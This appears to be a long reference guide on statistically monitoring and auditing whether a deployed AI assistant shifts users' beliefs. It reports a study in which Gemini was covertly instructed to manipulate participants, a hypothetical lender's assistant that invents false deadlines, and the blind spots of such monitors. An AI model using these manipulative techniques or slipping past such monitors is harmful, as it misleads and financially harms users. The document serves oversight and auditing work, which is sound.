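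This argument does not require the streams to be independent, which is useful because a new user can also be over 65 and the same news reaches everybody. The original procedure for p-values requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) extends the e-value version to running tests like the ones described here. The drawback of the e-value version is low power. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its actual false discovery rate is often much lower than the limit, so it misses effects it could have found.

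In the earlier example of 1,000 streams, ordinary tests at the 5% limit could raise 50 false alarms alongside eight true ones. With Wang and Ramdas's procedure, if eight streams raise alarms, each must have an e-value of at least 2,500. Dividing the 5% limit by 1,000 instead would require an e-value of at least 20,000 for each alarm. The 5% is again an average over all possible data, not the chance that a particular alarm is false.

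### When the monitor never stops

The procedure keeps its guarantee at any stopping time if each stream's test starts with one dollar and adds no more. Monitors for a long deployment usually add a fresh dollar every day, as e-detectors do. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that these monitors can't control the false discovery rate in the ordinary sense, because any monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of one.

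To see why, suppose no stream ever changes. A finite average run length means a false alarm is certain to occur eventually. If the operator waits for that alarm and then reports it, everything in the report is false. Making false alarms rarer only delays such a report.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to judge errors relative to how long the operator has been waiting. They call the measure "error over patience". For the false discovery rate, it is the largest possible value, over all rules for when to stop and all times at which streams might change, of

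false discovery rate at the time of the report / expected length of monitoring

If this is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected length of monitoring. To keep the rate at or below 5% for any report within a year, an operator who updates the monitors once a day sets α to 0.05/365. The thresholds are still K / (α × r), but the operator applies them to the values of the e-detectors. With five groups, they are 36,500 for the first rank, 18,250 for the second and about 12,200 for the third.

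The operator can use the data to decide when to report, whether after the first alarm, after several, or on any other day of that year. Over two years of monitoring, the same thresholds limit the rate to 10%. After twenty years the limit reaches 100% and is uninformative. Once a stream has drifted, it no longer counts towards the limit, because an alarm about it would not be false.

Choosing when to report can greatly increase the rate of false reports. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 time steps and reported the first alarm in each run. When no stream had changed, their procedure produced a false report in 2.7% of runs. An older procedure that limits the false discovery rate only at times fixed in advance produced one in 91%. When half the streams changed, the new procedure needed an average of 77 observations per stream to flag 80% of them, compared with 112 for a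 version with the same threshold for every stream.

To get an ordinary limit on false discoveries, however long the monitoring lasts, an operator can give later start dates smaller stakes, as in the stricter monitor of the last section. Changes that begin late again take longer to detect. An operator who only needs to know that some group has changed can add up the values of all five e-detectors and raise the alarm when the total reaches 36,500. In the simulations, methods that combine streams in this general way were usually faster, but they don't identify which group changed.

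These guarantees all require each bet to be fair given the data from every stream, not just its own. Suppose new users' answers enter one stream on Monday, and the same people's answers enter the over-65s' stream on Tuesday. Someone who sees both streams can use Monday's data to partly predict Tuesday's result and could stop or bet accordingly. The operator can avoid this by entering each batch of answers into all the streams at the same deadline.

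### Groups that nobody thought to define

A list of groups helps only if it includes the affected group. An assistant might have an unusual effect on recently divorced users, or on people who write to it late at night, and the operator may not think of either. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in software that reads transcripts. Detectors trained to recognise the exploitation of some vulnerabilities did worse on a vulnerability missing from their training data.

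Adam and colleagues designed CLASH to find harmed groups from the data. It uses machine learning to predict how the treatment affects each participant, based on traits such as age. Each prediction leaves out that participant's own result, because otherwise people who did badly by chance would look harmed. CLASH then converts the predictions into a probability that the treatment harmed each person, and runs an ordinary stopping test that gives more weight to people with higher probabilities. With enough data, this works almost as well as knowing the harmed group from the start, but the guarantee holds only for large samples.

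A betting test can use the same idea with an exact guarantee. Before each user's second answer arrives, the operator uses data from past users to predict how strongly the assistant affects people like this one, and bets more when it expects a large effect. If the assistant moves no group of users upwards, every bet is fair or unfavourable, however poor the predictions are. The null hypothesis must be that no group moves upwards, rather than that the average change is zero. If the assistant moved one group up and another down so that the average change was zero, bets placed only on the first group would still make money.

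Learning which groups respond differently takes time and personal data. For example, the operator has to know which users recently divorced to discover that they respond differently. The groups that matter most are often defined by illness, distress or debt. A stored list of vulnerable users could also do harm if it leaked or a sales team obtained it.

Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by using a tool called Clio, which gave them summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the raw text. This protection also limited what they could learn. They could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person over time, and they measured a conversation's potential for harm because they mostly couldn't observe actual harm. A belief monitor has to link the kind of user someone is to how that user's answers change, and this approach removes that link.

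A reasonable compromise would be for software to assign each consenting user to a broad group, store only the group and the change in belief under a random identifier, and delete the rest. The operator could also refuse to define any group below a minimum size. Consent remains a problem, because people in distress may be less willing to take part, and the monitor would then have the least data on the users who most need protection. With 2,000 surveys a day, a group that makes up one in 300 users supplies about seven answers a day even if everyone consents.

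### When the assistant changes in response to the monitor

An operator will eventually change the assistant because of what the monitor found, for example by retraining a model after an alarm or choosing the version with the smallest measured drift. The data then depend on earlier results, which would invalidate many ordinary tests. The betting test's limit on false alarms still holds, because its proof requires only that the average change be at most zero given everything that has happened so far. The method in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* likewise stays valid when the model is retrained or the auditor changes how it samples people.

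The test's power has no such guarantee. The waiting times in this reference assume a steady drift on a question in the operator's survey. The test misses influence that stays below the detection floor and any influence on topics outside the survey. This can happen without anyone intending it. If an operator keeps choosing models that do well on the same ten questions, those ten will gradually stop representing all the others. Williams and colleagues found something similar when continued safety training improved their models' benchmark scores without making the models much less harmful.

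Choosing topics at random is the best defence against this. Suppose an auditor keeps a list of 200 questions and draws ten at random each month. If the assistant shifts beliefs on five of the 200, each month's draw has a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and over a year the chance is about 96%. The auditor can also use a random sample to estimate the average drift over the whole list, which isn't possible with a fixed set of ten questions.

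The test can still miss a drift on a question that has been drawn. With 2,000 surveys a day divided among ten questions, each question gets about 6,000 answers a month. With a comparison group, that is enough to detect a drift of about 1.4 points. Drawing five questions a month would lower the detectable drift to about one point, but the chance of including an affected question during the year would fall to about 78%.

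The people who train and adjust the assistant should not see the draw until the month is over. This secrecy conflicts with the earlier advice to publish a plan in advance, which stops an auditor from swapping questions after seeing the results. The auditor can solve this by depositing the list and the analysis plan with a third party before the month begins and publishing both afterwards. The groups and the random draw can go into the same deposit.

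The operator compares results on the routine questions with results on held-out questions, which it never uses to train or adjust a model or to choose between versions. If the routine questions show a drift of 0.1 points and the held-out ones show 0.9, the routine monitor now understates the drift. The operator can test this gap with the same kind of bet. Once a result on a held-out question has led to a change in the assistant, that question becomes a routine one, and the operator needs a new held-out question to replace it.

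These precautions still leave the operator in charge of the survey, the random assignment and the data. An outside auditor can check the operator's work by recruiting its own panel, assigning members at random to use the assistant or an alternative, and asking its own questions. The operator should not know who the members are, so that they get the same service as everyone else. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies a simpler version of this task, in which an auditor repeatedly queries a deployed model to test whether it treats two groups equally within a regulatory tolerance, without needing access to its parameters or training data. This method is encouraging for outside audits in general, but it tests a model's decisions, and an auditor of users' beliefs also has to recruit people.

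The auditor's choice of panel limits the drift it can detect. With a panel of 10,000, half of them in the comparison group, it can detect an average drift of about 1.1 points. A group that makes up 2% of the panel has only 200 members, so the auditor could detect drift within that group only if it averaged nearly eight points. An auditor worried about vulnerable users should recruit more of them than a representative sample would contain. It should also keep the same people for months, because it can't learn from new users how an assistant affects someone who has confided in it for a year.

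## What to do and what to say after an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator knows only that the evidence against the null hypothesis has passed the threshold. The cause could be a fault in the survey, honest information or manipulation, and the public statement should be different for each. Investigators should first try to rule out the explanations that are easiest to test, while preserving evidence they will need later.

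### Preserve the evidence

The operator should first copy everything the test used: the raw answers, the assignment records, the log of bets, the analysis plan and the code. A third party should hold the copy so that nobody can later accuse the operator of changing the plan to fit the result.

The operator also has to keep the model version available for retesting. If the drift looks dangerous, the operator can withdraw the model from the public and still offer it to a small panel of people who have agreed to take part.

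The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the European Commission's AI Office order an operator to retain data and documents. A private auditor has no such power, so it should finish its own replication before telling the operator about the alarm.

### Check the survey and the random assignment

Investigators should next recompute the result from the raw answers, preferably with code that someone else wrote. They should look for changed wording, a moved slider, duplicate users, late answers that entered the wrong batch, and a reversed sign in the comparison group.

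Random assignment is easy to check. If a fair coin flip assigned 12,000 users, each group should have about 6,000. A split of 6,200 to 5,800 would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 tests, so the assignment is almost certainly faulty if that happens. If the assigned groups are equal but the numbers who answered are not, the problem is more likely to be selective response. The two groups' average first ratings should also be close, because users gave them before the conversation. With 6,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance rarely produces a gap above 0.9 points between the averages.

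An operator that wants to dismiss an alarm can usually find something odd to blame. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A fault should therefore count as the explanation only if it could have produced a drift of the observed size and direction. Even then, the operator should correct the fault and test again on new users, because the test loses its guarantee against false alarms if the correction is chosen after seeing the data it is applied to.

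After these checks, investigators should look for outside events that changed what the assistant told people or who was using it. The comparison group already removes the effect of news that affects everyone equally.

### Locate the drift and estimate its size

Splitting the data by topic and model version will usually suggest a cause, but it may be the wrong one. If an investigator compares 50 subgroups and none has drifted, the largest estimate will still be about 2.2 standard errors above zero on average. The suspected cause is therefore a hypothesis to test on new users. If it is a model update, the operator can randomly assign these users to the old version, the new version or the comparison condition.

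The estimate at the moment of the alarm is also unreliable, because alarms tend to come when chance has pushed the average up. In the running example with a comparison group, a bet tuned to a one-point drift can reach $20 after 4,000 conversations only if the estimated difference is about two points. If the true drift is one point, the estimate from an alarm this early is about twice the true value.

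A confidence sequence better shows how uncertain the estimated drift is. If the alarm comes after 12,000 conversations, the estimate is about 1.0 points, and the tuned confidence sequence runs from −0.2 to 2.2. It can include zero even though the test has rejected the null, because it allows for drifts of many sizes in both directions. By 60,000 conversations, or a month of surveys, the margin has shrunk to about 0.6 points. An operator that publishes an estimate should wait for this narrower interval.

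### Repeat the test on new users

Suppose the first test stopped with an e-value of 25. The operator recruits new users for both groups, starts a second test at an e-value of 1, and ends it with an e-value of 8. Multiplying the two final e-values gives 200. If the assistant has no effect, the chance of a product of 200 or more is at most 1 in 200.

The operator may multiply the two e-values only if the second has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given everything that happened in the first test. This condition holds if the second test uses new users, fresh random assignment and a betting rule fixed before their answers arrive. The first result may prompt the second test, but the operator has to include the second result whatever it is. A second e-value of 0.4, for example, would have reduced the combined evidence to 10. An operator who runs three replications and includes only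 the best one breaks the condition.

The combined 200 is weaker evidence if the first result came from a search. Among 1,000 streams without drift, up to 40 could reach 25 by chance, and up to five of those could then reach 8 in a replication. This evidence may be enough for a restriction, but under the tiered thresholds an accusation requires a combined value of about 1,000, so the replication would have to reach 40 instead of 8. For a one-point drift, that takes about seven days instead of four.

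If the replication uses a different wording, the combined value of 200 is evidence against the claim that neither wording shows any drift. A statement about the new wording alone must be based only on the value of 8 from the replication.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Even a very large e-value is evidence of drift, not of manipulation. Investigators could try counting manipulative passages in transcripts and attributing the drift to manipulation if the count is high. The study of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the best evidence on whether this works.

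The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants gave a view from 0 to 100, for example on police use of live facial recognition, on how to split money between a safe and a risky fund, or on which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read slanted information cards, and the rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving their views in one direction. Under explicit steering, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, while under non-explicit steering it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

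Participants then gave their view again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. In health, they could ask for advice and give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants this afterwards.

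A language model measured the method by searching the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means casting some group as bad outsiders. The table compares the frequency of these cues with what participants did. A belief counts as flipped if a participant who had disagreed with the goal crossed the midpoint, and as strengthened if one who was neutral or agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the goal.

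| Public policy experiments | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Information cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the frequency of cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the model. Both versions did significantly better than the cards on every outcome except donations.

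In the other subjects, instructions to manipulate sometimes did make the model more effective. In finance, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief under explicit steering, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering and 17% with the cards. In health, explicit steering flipped 55% of opposing beliefs, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering and 46% with the cards. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether more frequent cues caused these differences.

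Participants were less likely to move towards the model's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it used othering or tried to make them distrust their sources of information. These correlations are exploratory and uncorrected for multiple comparisons. The model may also have turned to fear or guilt when a participant resisted, which would make these cues look ineffective even if they worked.

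### How to read transcripts after an alarm

Finding many manipulative cues after an alarm therefore doesn't show that they caused the drift, and finding few doesn't rule out the assistant as the cause. The PUPPET results support this, because most detectors' scores were unrelated to belief change.

Transcripts are still the best evidence of what the assistant told people, but the people and models that read them often disagree. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge was right on 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. Expert raters agreed with lay raters no more than expected by chance, and with the judge only slightly more.

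Investigators should therefore mix transcripts from the assistant and the comparison group and give them to readers who don't know which is which. The readers need the comparison because even a harmless model will produce some suspicious passages. In simulated conversations where the model's only instruction was to help someone decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses.

An experiment can test whether a technique is causing the drift. If investigators suspect that false urgency shifts users' beliefs, they can remove it from the assistant's responses to a random half of new panel members. If the drift disappears in that half, the technique probably caused it. Investigators also need the assistant's instructions and training records, which may reveal a goal that no single transcript shows.

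### What the evidence supports saying

Each of these four statements needs evidence that the ones above it don't.

| Statement | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| "Beliefs moved" | A confidence sequence for users' average change that excludes zero |
| "The assistant moved them" | A difference from a randomly assigned comparison group, repeated on new users |
| "It did so by deceptive or manipulative means" | Transcripts or instructions that show the technique, and an experiment that removes it |
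| "Harm resulted" | Records of worse decisions or losses in the assistant group than in the comparison group |

The second statement should name the comparison group, since the size of the effect depends on it.

Establishing a breach of the EU's AI Act requires more than the third statement. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm must have followed or be reasonably likely. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), all of these conditions must be met, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines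 on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Belief drift alone can't establish a breach of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, because the ban concerns behaviour. The ban applies even if the company didn't mean to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so a regulator doesn't necessarily have to prove intent. A randomised comparison of what users did could help show an effect. Harm is harder to establish by experiment, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to participants. Akbulut and colleagues measured much milder outcomes for this reason.

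The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Enforcement began only in August 2026. The July amendment left the manipulation clause unchanged but added two bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

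Auditors still have little practice to guide them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans, found too little experience to justify changing the list. The review accepts that companion and mental-health chatbots could fall under the existing bans if they manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It did not find that AI-generated personas for political messaging met the threshold for a new ban. The review also drew on a database of 3,791 AI incidents, but these came mostly from media coverage, so a one-point drift that no user notices would probably never appear in the database.

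### An innocent case

Suppose a general-purpose assistant raises agreement with the statement "Heat pumps can heat a home through a cold winter". The first test stops at 25 and the replication at 8, as above. The survey and the assignment pass every check. The drift appears only with a new model version, which can look up a recent government field trial.

Investigators hide the field trial from the assistant for a random half of new panel members, and the drift in that half falls almost to zero. Readers with opposing views on energy policy then check 300 randomly chosen transcripts without knowing which group each came from. They find that the assistant described the trial accurately, including its unfavourable results on cost. The assistant's instructions contain no sales goal. The readers find no deception in the sample, but up to about 1% of all transcripts could still contain it.

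The operator could publish this: "On a 100-point scale, access to the assistant raised average agreement about 1.3 points more than access to a search engine did (95% confidence sequence: 0.7 to 1.9). Most of the rise came from a government study that the assistant began to cite in March. We found no deceptive techniques in 300 transcripts. We did not measure whether users bought heat pumps."

The statement concedes that the assistant moved beliefs. An operator that announced a "false alarm" would be wrong, because the drift was real.

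### A case of manipulation

Suppose a lender's assistant raises agreement with "One new loan would make my debts cheaper to repay" by four points compared with a version that has no sales instructions. The first test stops at an e-value of 40 and the replication at 60, which multiply to a combined e-value of 2,400. The drift is largest among users who mention money worries.

Readers who don't know which group a conversation came from find a false deadline, such as an offer that ends tonight, in 54 of 300 conversations with the assistant and in none of 300 from the comparison group. The lender's instructions required these deadlines, although no offer ever expired. The lender removes the instruction from the public service. The auditor then tests both versions on a paid panel with invented debts, and explains the test to the participants afterwards. Without the deadlines, the drift falls from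 about four points to 0.6.

According to loan records, 600 of 10,000 assistant users took the loan before the withdrawal, compared with 400 of 10,000 comparison users. On average, borrowers will pay €900 more than they would have on their old debts. The difference suggests about 200 extra loans, but we can't tell from it which borrowers would otherwise have refused.

The auditor could publish this: "Between May and July, on the lender's instructions, its assistant told users about deadlines that did not exist. These deadlines made users more favourable to a new loan. About 200 more people per 10,000 took one than in the comparison group, and borrowers typically paid more as a result. We have sent the evidence to the national authority, which can decide whether the practice broke the law."

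The auditor should leave open whether €900 counts as significant harm, because that is a legal question. A second ban may be relevant. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises it as covering systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. If the lender had built its assistant on another company's model, the case would go to a national authority. The AI Office handles assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and assistants that are part of a very large platform or search engine.

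### The developer's right to reply

Before publishing an accusation, the auditor should send the developer the draft, the analysis code and as much of the data as users' privacy allows. The developer may know about a flaw in the test that an outsider could not have found, such as an experiment that ran at the same time. Two or three weeks is probably enough time for the developer to reply, and the auditor should publish the reply beside the finding. If the assistant may be harming people, a temporary restriction on it should not wait for the reply.

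If the developer offers another explanation, the two sides should agree in writing on what result would count against it, then test the explanation on new users. Otherwise the developer could keep proposing explanations until the public lost interest.

The AI Office must follow a similar procedure under the 2026 regulation. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides that the company broke the rules, and the company has limited access to the file. The company can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, with the names of the parties.

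### What to publish when there is no alarm

If an operator publishes results only after an alarm, readers can't tell whether the monitor has found no drift or isn't working. The operator should publish results on a fixed schedule, including the questions it asked, the response rates in each group and the confidence sequence for each question.

The report can offer more reassurance if the operator concentrated its surveys on fewer questions. If it surveyed 60,000 conversations on one question and estimated a drift close to zero, the confidence sequence would fit inside a one-point tolerance. If it spread the same surveys over ten questions, the margin for each question would be about 1.8 points, and the operator could say only that it had detected no drift.

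The operator can also test the monitor with a drill. In a copy of the data, someone outside the monitoring team adds one point to the assistant users' changes and runs the whole analysis again. If this doesn't trigger an alarm within the expected time, the lack of an alarm on the real data is weak evidence against drift.

Even a well-tested monitor can miss manipulation that does not move the average. A report of no drift should therefore include a separate check of transcripts, and should not call the assistant "safe" or "free of manipulation" based on the survey.
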